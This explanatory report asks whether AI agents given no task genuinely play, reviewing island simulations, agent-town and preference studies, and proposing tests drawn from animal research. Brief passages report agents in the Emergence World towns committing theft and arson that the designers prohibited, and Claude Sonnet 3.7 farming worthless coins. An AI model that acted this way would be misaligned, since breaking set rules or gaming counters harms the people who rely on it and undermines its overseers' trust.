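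The human operator may have influenced some of this. The operator spoke only when an agent asked a question, but the answers could suggest ideas. The operator told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. One of the Opus agents asked what it would mean to win at their conversation. The operator replied that it was not an infinite game, citing mortality, and the agent went on to conclude that scarcity creates meaning.

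It is hard to say whether any of this was play. The o3 agents talked about versions and requirements, as an engineer might. The judge from the island would have scored all eighteen runs at zero because it counted only physical activity. That rule makes sense for agents with bodies, but Szeider's agents had only ideas and words to play with, and a person can play with those too.

Szeider's study also gives a reason to be cautious about using models as judges. He had each of the six models rate all eighteen histories on a ten-point scale, from no experience at all to the full experience of a mature human. The ratings correlated at only 0.23, and different models gave the same history anything from 1 to 9. GPT-5's average rating was 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's was 6.9. Models may agree more about play, because whether an agent hopped around a ring of blocks is a much clearer question than whether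 it has experiences. Still, having models from other companies judge the island's transcripts would be an easy check.

Nachkov and colleagues gave their agent less freedom. They told Qwen3-4B, a small model, to propose a task whenever a user hadn't supplied one, solve it and save a summary. They also encouraged it to be curious, and it could list, read and write files. When it chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and the researchers attribute them to the model's training data.

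Unlike agent 12, this agent sometimes set itself the same task again because it had forgotten to record finishing it, so it wasn't building variations on its earlier work. Its tasks became more diverse when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, its actions and the outcome together. It didn't look around its files unless encouraged to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. Nachkov and colleagues describe these results without measuring how often each thing happened, and their model was far smaller than those on the island.

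*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gives little reason to expect play as a matter of course. The researchers put ten models, mostly small or older ones, into folders of realistic records from a city budget, a hospital, a college and a river-monitoring programme. The agents got prompts such as "Do what you want." and had up to 50 turns. Only 18.7 per cent of the 1,800 runs without a specific task produced a document or a task of the agent's own, compared with 16.0 per cent in earlier runs of the same models in an almost empty folder. When the researchers asked for a short summary, 86.0 per cent of runs produced something.

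Kozachek and Srivastava class 80.3 per cent of the open-ended runs as idle, meaning that the run reached its limit without the agent writing a file. Most of these agents were busy reading. Agents spent more than a quarter of all turns in the study on files they had already read. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent remarked that it needed an instruction. In a typical run, Llama 3.1, the least purposeful of the models they describe, spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders and also created four empty ones.

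An agent can also keep busy without having chosen anything. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" while agents were partway through text-based household, science and shopping tasks. The agents often carried on with ordinary actions, and some first acknowledged that the task was missing. They could still see their earlier steps, which may have given them enough to continue from, but the result suggests that activity without a task is not necessarily evidence of a goal.

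Running agents for longer doesn't by itself make them start more on their own. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) ran for months and talked with people and each other on the chat service Discord. At first they did almost nothing but react to messages. As more agents joined, they reacted to each other as well, but still started little on their own. The designers thought the agents had weak mechanisms for self-directed work and lived in a world where they could hardly earn enough to support themselves. After the designers changed the set-up and gave each agent a basic income of 15 dollars a day, self-initiated messages became the majority.

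The island agents ran on a more capable model than most of the folder agents. They also had thirty hours instead of 50 turns, notes that lasted, and objects to throw. Any of these differences could explain why they did more. Capability probably matters, since Haiku scored much lower than Opus on the same island. But Haiku still played there, which suggests that a less capable model may also find something to do if its world contains more than budget files.

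## Whether that behaviour comes from human text, training or the situation

The agents on the island had no task, but Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, has said that the system did not "suddenly magically decide to play". *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that he called it an artefact that had learned from human culture and been trained by Anthropic's engineers. Cloos and colleagues also wrote instructions for the agents and built the island, and either the instructions or the island could have encouraged play.

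That leaves four possible sources, which lead us to expect different things.

| Where the play comes from | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Human text: the model imitates the games, castaways and explorers it has read about | Familiar human activities, and similar behaviour from any model trained on similar text |
| Character training: the developer has trained the model to be curious | Different behaviour from different developers' models under the same instructions, and habits that survive a change of instructions |
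| The prompt and persona: the agent acts as its instructions describe it | Little play without the persona text, and plenty from any capable model that receives it |
| The world and the loop: there are things to throw, and a program keeps the agent going | Different behaviour from the same model in another world, or when it can leave |

The behaviour can have more than one of these sources. An agent might know about basketball from its training text, be inclined to try it because of later training, and play it on the island because there is a ring.

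### Taking away the persona text

The persona is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can delete it. Cloos and colleagues used a file called SOUL.md to tell the agent that it was "naturally curious", got "bored easily", and loved exploring and learning. They also gave it strong opinions and permission to joke and swear. In the main prompt, they called the agent "a being living in your world" and told it to adopt the persona's tone.

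These instructions are part of the ground rules and mention exploration by name, so exploration in the thirteen main runs is a poor candidate for emergence. Towers, drawings and sports are better candidates because the instructions don't mention them.

The researchers then ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the file. They cut their own prompt down to the location of the agent's workspace, a note that it would persist, and a way to look up the world's commands. After thirty hours, a language model read the agents' memory files and checked them against a fixed list of activities, as it had for the main runs. Cloos and colleagues saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

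So the persona text seems unnecessary for Opus 4.7, although five runs are enough to detect only a large effect. Eight of the thirteen main agents (62 per cent) reached the top of the Spire. If the persona had doubled an agent's chances, only 31 per cent would get there without it. A group of five would still include two or more successful agents about half the time, and two out of five isn't clearly different from eight out of thirteen.

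The list also leaves out how an agent did something. An agent that stacks ten cubes and walks away gets the same entry as one that names the tower and holds a ceremony for it. Since the persona file specified a human tone, it may have made the ceremonies more likely even if it had no effect on the stacking.

These five agents still received suggestions from Claude Code's default prompt, the automatic reply and the memory templates, which had space for techniques they had learned. An agent that reads such a template could reasonably conclude that someone expects it to do things.

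### Changing the model

Cloos and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the persona and the full prompt but changing the model. Five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the coding assistant Codex, and five ran on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in its assistant Kimi Code.

| Model and software | Persona text | Agents | Range of activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | yes | 13 | wide |
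| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | no, and a reduced prompt | 5 | no clear difference |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | yes | 5 | much narrower; one agent recorded building a tower |
| Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code | yes | 5 | much narrower; no agent recorded a pattern on the ground |

Only one of the ten GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents recorded reaching the Spire. If they had been as likely to reach it as the thirteen Opus agents, a gap this large between the two groups would occur about 3 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The Codex agents spent much of their time resting or working on their files. Cloos told ČT24 that Claude Code and Codex can both explore and play when people let them, though this seems slightly overstated for Codex.

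Part of this gap could come from differences in note-taking, though that is probably not the main reason. The list of activities includes only what the agents wrote down, and the Codex agents' memory files grew more slowly, so the list may have missed more of what they did. But the researchers also made timelines from the full transcripts, and those show the Codex agents acting in the world less.

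Opus agents did as wide a range of things without the persona text as with it, while GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents did far less even with it. The island, the automatic reply and the memory templates were the same throughout, so the difference must lie largely in the model and its software.

This experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the coding assistant, because they changed together. Each assistant has its own default prompt and tools, which the researchers left in place. Instructions in a default prompt to be brief and stick to the user's request might discourage play in any model. Running one model in two assistants would separate the two effects. Running GPT-5.5 and Kimi without the persona would also help, because the persona text may have made them more active.

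Haiku 4.5 scored much lower for play than Opus 4.7. This suggests that the model matters, since the comparison didn't involve another company's software, but the gap may partly reflect a difference in competence.

### What human text supplies

Almost everything the agents did already has a human name. Agent 9 spent much of the second half of its run laying out patterns, including a sundial, Orion, Cassiopeia, the Big Dipper and the Southern Cross. Its observations included no images and no sky, so it had never seen a star. It is hard to see where Cassiopeia could have come from except human writing.

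The island itself also contained human language, since each object in the agents' observations had an English name, such as Spire, Peak or Ring. Agent 9's notes describe a route to the top through SteppingStone, TowerBase and Summit, which appear to be the designers' names for the platforms. A model that knows English could take "SteppingStone" as a hint about how to use the platform, with or without a persona. The researchers could test how much these names matter by replacing them with numbers.

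Human text seems to explain which games the agents chose much better than it explains why Opus agents started so many. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 must also have been trained on a great deal of text about basketball and towers, yet their agents rarely made use of it. The companies don't publish their full training data, so some of the difference between the models could come from differences in that data.

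### What Anthropic trains for

Character training could explain the gap between developers. In 2024, Anthropic described a stage of training meant to give Claude traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic also trains Claude using the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. These include curiosity, and Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to be able to have fun and play where appropriate.

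This weakens the claim that play emerged in Opus 4.7. If Anthropic named play among the things it hoped for and trained the model towards that description, then play was in the ground rules, at least in outline. The butterflies and the hopping game were not in those rules, but Anthropic's publications don't make clear whether training ever rewarded anything closer to them than a playful remark in a conversation.

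Training can also leave a model with habits that nobody intended. Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself* quotes a 2025 assessment in which Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

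The same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role. Because it appears in such different settings, it probably comes more from the model than from any one prompt. Szeider's task-free agents fit this too, since all three running Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised and all three running GPT-5 gave themselves projects. But training could still have contributed to drift that emerged "without intentional training". If a company trains a model to be curious and warm, two copies may well encourage each other in those traits until they exchange blessings.

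A more direct test would compare a finished model's behaviour on the island with that of its base model, which has learned only to continue text. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would be hard to interpret, because a base model might fail to play only because it couldn't issue valid commands. A better comparison would use a version trained to operate tools but without character training, which usually only the developer could make.

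### What the world and the loop contribute

Anthropic's two copies of Claude could only talk, and they talked about existence, while the island agents had cubes and mostly used them. The comparison is loose because these were different versions of Claude, but an agent's surroundings clearly limit what it can do with its freedom.

Keeping a model going can also produce behaviour that it would not have reached if it had been able to stop. When Anthropic let the two copies end their conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically finished before the spiritual stage. On the island, the agents could end a turn but not the run, and some of their odder projects may have come from having to continue for hours.

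The hourly reset probably made the behaviour look more like play. Agent 12 made one figure an hour from its second hour to its last, and each reset gave it the same materials and a list of what it had already made. The agent chose each new shape, but much of the repetition followed the researchers' timetable. Without the resets, it would have had to take its anchor apart to make a sailboat, and it might not have bothered. The researchers could test this by clearing the conversation every hour but leaving the objects where they were.

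The situation cannot explain everything, because thirteen agents with identical islands and instructions soon began doing different things. Chance and memory may account for much of the difference. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one agent may happen to make a heart while another climbs a platform. Each then reads about it in its notes an hour later, which gives it a reason to do more of the same. But neither chance nor the island explains why the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents did so much less there.

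### Playing a part

In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, which depends on both human text and the prompt. The model has learned to continue text, so when the text so far describes a certain kind of speaker, it produces what such a speaker would plausibly say next. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions is supposed to have thought of an object, but it need not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same clues.

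Agent 1's 22nd hour looks a lot like a performance. It noticed that its earlier rock throws had scattered 25 blocks across a plain, and called them an "accidental stone forest". The coming reset would erase them, so it decided on a closing walk and wrote, "I want to feel it now." It walked between four points, threw a stone into the sky and said goodbye to the world until the next session. On the role-play account, the model wrote this scene much as a novelist might write one for a castaway, so we don't have to suppose that it wanted to feel anything.

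Cloos and colleagues reply that the agents cannot merely have been replaying examples memorised in training, because they had never encountered this island and what they learned there helped them with later tasks. This is a sound argument against copying. No training text could have taught the agents that thrown blocks on this island inherit part of the thrower's velocity, because Codex made up that rule while writing the simulator.

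But a performance can include new behaviour. An actor can improvise in an unfamiliar situation, and one who plays a scientist by running real experiments will get real results. The agents' learning is good evidence that they could solve new problems, but it doesn't show whether they were playing a character when they did.

Removing the persona file made no clear difference to the behaviour, which suggests that the file had not assigned the role. A supporter of the role-play account could answer that Claude is also a character, one that Anthropic's training supplies when no other is available, but that makes the account similar to the explanation from character training. A persona that conflicted with play would better distinguish the two. If an agent assigned the role of a night watchman who hates games still made butterflies out of cubes, the role would be very unlikely to explain the behaviour.

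The work impressed Eunice Yiu, who studies cognition at UC Berkeley, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, which draws on her comments to MIT Technology Review. But she would like stronger evidence about the thinking that produces the behaviour. She thinks the models might be playing, but that the paper doesn't establish it. Burghardt agreed that the work meets some of his criteria, *Media Monitor* reports. Both can be right, because most of his criteria concern observable behaviour, while she is asking what produces it. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanisms inside the agents.

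### Emergence World

A larger experiment shows how easily a set-up can produce behaviour that looks spontaneous. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for fifteen days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the town. Each copy had ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 commands. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

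| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | no crimes; 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 crimes |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few crimes and no votes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | violence and arson; everyone dead within four days |
| All four | 3 | crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

Each of these agents had a role, such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator, and would die if it ran out of energy. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that their goal was to survive by earning energy through approved activities. Stealing could therefore have been a means of survival, unlike throwing a cube through a ring for no reward.

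The best-known story from the towns involves two agents called Flora and Mira. According to Live Science, they named each other as romantic partners, grew disillusioned with the town's government and set fire to several buildings. Mira later regretted this and campaigned to have herself switched off. The designers had provided most of the parts of this story. "Romantic partner" was one of twenty relationship labels that agents could assign. Arson was a built-in command, although the designers also prohibited it. Agents could also remove one another by vote. Flora and Mira's combination of these options may still have been new. On the island, by comparison, the designers supplied throwing but no command for bowling.

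Emergence World helps with one gap in the island study. Akkil and colleagues ran every model in the same agent software, so the differences between their four single-model towns cannot come from different coding assistants. Models can evidently behave very differently under the same rules, although this experiment measured crime, voting and survival, not play. Agents in the mixed town also behaved differently from agents running the same model in a single-model town, so a model's habits can depend on the other agents in its town.

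Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found the same broad outcome, but their detailed figures come from one representative run per town. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University told Live Science that open-ended environments make it harder to isolate causes. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway, warned against reading too much into single runs. He added that many supposedly open-ended environments give their agents specific guidance.

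### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is even harder to use as evidence. People set up the agents, could write their personas and could tell them what to post. Human instructions may therefore explain some of the posts about consciousness and religion that seemed to show agents amusing themselves while their owners were away. The security company Wiz also found that the site had no reliable way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, so people could pose as one.

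A strange post on Moltbook might therefore come from an agent acting on its own, an agent following its owner's orders, or the owner. A researcher would need the agent's instructions and its private exchanges with its owner to tell which, and readers of the site normally see neither. Cloos and colleagues had a complete record of each run on the island, and no human intervened during it.

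## Whether the agents have preferences or only varied behaviour

Even a complete record of what an agent did may not show what it prefers. One island agent made pictures and another learned to juggle. But a program that picked an activity at random every hour would also produce a varied record, and thirteen copies of it would produce thirteen different records. To find a preference, we have to offer an agent the same choice many times, change the conditions, and see whether its choices follow a pattern.

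### Telling a preference from noise

Suppose three robots can each play with blocks, rest, or explore the room next door. Experimenters offer each robot this choice 100 times in each of three conditions. The table gives invented results in the order play, rest, explore.

| Robot | Full battery, new room next door | Full battery, familiar room next door | Low battery, familiar room next door | Total |
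|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 33, 35, 32 | 34, 31, 35 | 33, 34, 33 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Has a fixed preference for play | 61, 19, 20 | 58, 22, 20 | 60, 20, 20 | 179, 61, 60 |
| Has a preference that changes with its battery and experience | 20, 10, 70 | 70, 10, 20 | 10, 80, 10 | 100, 100, 100 |

The random robot and the robot with the changing preference have the same totals, but we can tell them apart by comparing conditions. A robot that chose at random would play between 24 and 43 times out of 100 in about 95 per cent of such tests, so it would hardly ever play 70 times in one condition and 10 in another. The robot with the fixed preference also varies its choices, but it has the same favourite in every condition.

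The experimenters would still have to check that the robot can move when its battery is low, since otherwise its 80 rests are failures.

The island agents never faced a repeated choice like this. Agent 12 made pictures hour after hour, but it wrongly believed that jumping did not help with climbing. Running a copy with corrected notes would show whether it preferred pictures to climbing or only thought that climbing was impossible.

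### Forced choices in language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions about what they would choose, which makes them easy to test for consistency. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, which gave them a probability for each choice.

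They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much the model values each outcome, that would explain these probabilities. In their model, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, so the probability $p_{xy}$ of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the kayak has a mean of 1 and a pet parrot a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time.

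If a model chooses the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over a horse, and the horse over the kayak, no set of utilities can fit its choices. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. The utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

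Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. So the ranking carried over, at least partly, to answers in the models' own words.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Nobody seems to have trained the models to rank kayaks against parrots, so the details of the ranking may well be emergent. But larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect comes from overlapping training text. The models may therefore have learned much of their ranking from people. They were also stating preferences about imagined outcomes, and never received what they chose.

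### How much depends on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes to a question can change a model's answer. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They listed the possible answers either from "Very important" down to "Not at all important" or in reverse, and asked the models to reply with either a number or the words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys.

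Models also judged pairs of job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. These prompt changes are less trivial than reversing a list, because thinking first can reasonably change a judgement, and people's survey answers also depend on the format.

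Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks, in which they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and buried the questions in software logs. The utilities of the two OpenAI models they report on, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stayed much the same. This is compatible with what Khan and colleagues found, because an average can be stable when individual answers are not. Suppose a model picks the kayak 95 per cent of the time when the kayak comes first and 45 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average over the two orders is 70 per cent, and it could be the same in French. But an agent that meets the choice once sees only one order, and that order determines which option it is more likely to take.

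The sharpest disagreement is over whether GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked the same model about pairs of countries, with and without a "No preference" option. The model favoured some countries over others when the option was missing, but chose "No preference" for every pair when it was available.

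The forced choice could therefore have turned indifference into an apparent preference. Someone who always takes the nearer of two identical cups doesn't value it more. However, this doesn't fully explain the exchange rate, because a habit of breaking ties one way should disappear when the other option saves ten times as many people. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of recalculating the exchange rates. The model may also have learned that "No preference" is the proper answer to such a question. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring a country when asked directly.

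Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, replied to Mazeika and colleagues with a different kind of test. If a model really prefers a kayak to a parrot, it should normally also prefer a kayak with a good paddle to the parrot. They varied the options like this and found significant incoherence even in the most capable models, with no sign that more capable models were more coherent. This result and the earlier finding about scale could both be true, because the tests measure different things. A model that ranked 500 fixed sentences by how pleasant they sounded would produce few circular preferences, but it could still fail the newer test if improving an option didn't make its sentence sound more pleasant.

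*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries also depends on its deployment context. It then fitted separate utilities to 50 outcomes in each context to test whether a model has a single value system.

Even stable choices may not reflect the preference they appear to show. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) examined choices between gambles and certain payments. A model that multiplies each prize by its probability and takes the larger result will be very consistent, but that consistency reflects a method of calculation more than an attitude to risk. The paper tentatively suggests that choices are stable when the scenario lets a model settle on a single norm, whether or not that norm is to maximise expected value. An agent on an island has no obvious norm for choosing between juggling and drawing, so stable choices there would be better evidence of a preference.

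### Choices with a price

People often say they like things they wouldn't pay for. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) therefore compared what three Claude models said with what they did, then attached costs and rewards to their choices.

Tagliabue and Dung first asked each model what it would like to talk about, 100 times with each of three prompts. When they asked what it would most like to talk about, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly named topics such as consciousness and understanding, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 named AI and creativity. They then built a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics, and the other rooms had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. Each session began with a tour, after which the agent could change rooms, read letters,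 return to the hallway or wait. They shuffled the rooms between sessions so that a habit of going to Room 1 wouldn't look like a preference for a topic.

Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, all the rooms were free. In the second, the agent had 200 coins and had to pay for entry once it had read four letters. The favourite room then cost 20 coins, the criticism room 2 and the others 10. In the third, the agent began to earn coins for entry instead, with 2 for the favourite room and 20 for the criticism room.

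| Average letters read per session: favourite room, criticism room | Free | Rooms charge | Rooms pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6, 2.0 | 6.0, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8, 2.3 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6, 2.4 | 3.3, 2.8 | 2.3, 5.8 |

When movement was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had said they liked. This is decent evidence of a preference, because they knew all the options and the rooms kept changing places. Sonnet 3.7 read about equally in every room, so its stated interests didn't predict its behaviour. Opus 4 still read slightly more in its favourite room when criticism paid ten times as much, but the other two models chose the higher pay.

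The condition with charges is weaker evidence than it first appears. The agents couldn't buy anything else with the coins, and nobody told them what the coins were for. One visit to every room cost only 42 of the 200 coins, and an agent that had paid could keep reading in that room. The averages also cover whole sessions, so they appear to include the four letters that each agent read before the charges started. Sonnet 4 began in its favourite room in 80 per cent of those sessions, so much of its average of 3.8 could come from free letters. Sonnet 4 also repeatedly got stuck in loops, such as paying to enter a room and leaving without reading anything.

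Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes by going in and out of the criticism room. By a strict behavioural standard, it preferred coins to letters, although the coins were worthless. It may have learned in training to treat any rising number as a score. If so, its behaviour reflects a habit of collecting points, which could hide other preferences.

Opus 4 also spent much of its time idle. It stayed in rooms or the hallway and wrote about "a need to pause and integrate these experiences". The program prompted some of this writing by inviting a diary entry every 30 seconds, but the agent could have continued reading. Since Opus 4 described these pauses as an "oasis" after difficult material, we could check whether it waited longer after criticism than after coding problems. If it did, its rest would follow a regular pattern, like the robot's when its battery is low.

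Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a wellbeing questionnaire designed for humans. The models generally answered differently when the prompt contained an irrelevant request, such as adding a flower after every word. Overall, Tagliabue and Dung think the models' statements and behaviour supported each other to a notable degree, more so in some models than others, but they can't be sure they measured welfare.

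### Which tasks Claude prefers

Anthropic also tests its models' preferences and reports the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which models chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks. In every model tested, the strongest predictors of a choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was.

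Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of any other model in the comparison. It was also the first model whose choices had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, meaning it tended to prefer complex tasks that left it room to explore on its own. The card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, also has a section on task preferences, according to *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a review of that card.

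A preference for helpful and harmless tasks is unsurprising, because Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless. The preference for difficulty and exploration is more interesting here, since a model that has it might well find something to do on an island. That preference could also come from training, if companies reward models for completing long and difficult tasks. A choice between two tasks doesn't show how much a model would give up for the one it prefers.

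*Model Welfare*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model's expressed preferences correlated with readings from emotion probes, which are simple detectors that researchers train to find representations of emotion concepts in a model's internal activity. The correlation makes it less likely that the choices are noise, but it doesn't establish that the model enjoys anything, because a model could also represent joy when it writes about a cheerful character.

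### Methods from animal research

Researchers have developed ways to measure how much an activity, such as dust-bathing for hens, matters to animals that can't say what they like. Three of these methods would work well on an agent that stacks blocks.

The simplest is to make access more expensive. An experimenter might put weights on a door, or require more presses of a lever, and count how often the animal still goes through. Economists call the result a demand curve and summarise its steepness as an elasticity:

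$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(q_2/q_1)}{\ln(p_2/p_1)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the numbers of visits at those prices. If a robot goes to its blocks 20 times a day when each visit uses one unit of charge, and 15 times when it uses four, the elasticity is −0.21. If its visits to an empty room fall from 20 to 5 over the same range, their elasticity is −1. At the higher price, the robot uses 60 units a day on the blocks, up from 20, but still only 20 on the empty room, so the blocks matter more to it. The price has to be in something the agent needs, such as battery charge. Tagliabue and Dung used coins, which their agents didn't need. They also used only one price for each room, so their results don't give a demand curve. Their work built on a trade-off test that, they report, Keeling and colleagues adapted for language models in 2024.

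Devaluation tests whether an agent acts to get a particular outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the lever. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If it presses less than before, it was pressing to get the food. If it presses just as much, it was probably acting out of habit.

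This test needs care when applied to play. Suppose a robot has been earning battery charge by building towers, and the experimenters make the charge useless by giving it a battery that never runs down. The robot would stop if it built only for charge and understood the change. It would continue if it liked building, but also if it built out of habit, at least until it learned that the charge was useless. On the island, the experimenters could tell agent 12 that nobody would keep its list of pictures anymore. If it stopped drawing, it had probably been drawing to extend the list.

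Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues ran something close to a devaluation test. They changed the nutrients in the coloured balls that their simulated animals ate, and the animals apparently kept choosing the same colours as before. But the balls were still nutritious and the animals could no longer learn, so the result shows a persistent habit more than a preference.

The remaining method is deprivation. Experimenters keep an animal from an activity for a while, then allow it again and measure how much the animal does it. If it does more than usual, the urge apparently built up during the wait. Simulated animals with bodily needs behave this way about food because their designers gave them a drive that grows with hunger. The interesting test would be to take the blocks away from an agent with no built-in drive to play, then see whether it played more when they came back and whether it would work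 harder to reach them.

A rebound would be hard to interpret in language-model agents like those on the island, because only their notes would carry information about the deprivation from one session to the next. An agent that read "no blocks for a week" might build much more than usual because a deprived person in a story would do so. Experimenters could test this by giving the same note, now false, to an agent that had played every day. If that agent reacted in the same way, the text would be enough to explain the rebound.

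No one seems to have published a devaluation test, a deprivation test or a demand curve for play in a language-model agent. All three experiments would be easy to run on the island, where the experimenters control the objects, the notes and the clock.

### Whether a trained preference is the agent's own

If an agent passed all these tests but its developer had trained it to like building, the preference could still be the agent's own rather than the developer's. The usual argument is that animals don't choose their preferences either. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but a child's desire for a sweet is still the child's own.

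A preference can be an agent's own even if it serves someone else's purpose, so a model could have preferences even though a company, unlike evolution, shapes it intentionally. Dog breeders bred retrievers to fetch because hunters wanted birds fetched, and a retriever that brings back a stick for the tenth time seems to want to fetch as much as any dog wants anything.

A model's preferences are also easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions. But upbringing, illness and drugs change people's preferences too, and we usually still think the earlier ones were their own.

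A better objection is that training can teach a model to talk about preferences it doesn't have. Evolution never rewarded an animal for claiming to like sugar, but a company can reward a model for giving a particular answer about itself. Tagliabue and Dung point out that if a model is rewarded for denying feelings, its denials aren't evidence. The same would be true of a model trained to say that it suffers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that Opus 4.7, the model on the island, answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. This is a good reason to trust a model's statements less than its choices when it has to give something up. But if those choices support a preference, the preference is no less real because it was trained.

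A language model can play many characters, and each may choose differently, so it can also be unclear whose preference we have found. A liking for building seems to belong to the character if it appears only when the prompt describes a castaway, but it is better attributed to the model if it persists across many different descriptions.

Some philosophers would say that a preference requires more than stable choices, such as consciousness or a particular internal structure. Tagliabue and Dung accept that their results don't provide strong evidence of preferences in that sense. A demand curve wouldn't show that an agent has such preferences either, because even a simple program could produce one.

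This report defines preferences by behaviour, so a trained preference counts as much as an evolved one. A preference's origin does matter when judging whether it emerged.

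## What evidence would show that play emerged

To show that play emerged, researchers must show that the behaviour is play and that nothing in the ground rules names it or directly rewards it. For example, if trainers rewarded an agent for building, its liking for blocks can still be its own, but that liking did not emerge. Each step of the standard below guards against a particular mistake.

### Seven steps

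1. **List the ground rules.** The list includes the objective, the body, the world, the order in which the agent meets problems, the starting data, every prompt, and whatever keeps the agent running. If any entry names or pays for the behaviour, the designers put it there. This guards against counting designed behaviour as emergent. Choices made in pilot runs belong on the list too. Cloos and colleagues adopted the hourly reset because it kept their agents from falling idle, so they had partly selected their set-up for activity.
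2. **Remove suspect components one at a time.** This guards against crediting the wrong component. Some components may also need removing together. If a persona and a memory template each encourage experiments, taking away either one may change nothing. The groups must also be large enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 40 per cent of agents playing, an experimenter needs about 23 agents in each group.
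3. **Show that the behaviour persists when it brings no reward and no useful information.** Otherwise work or exploration can pass for play. The agent has to keep learning during this test, and the test has to last long enough for old habits to fade.
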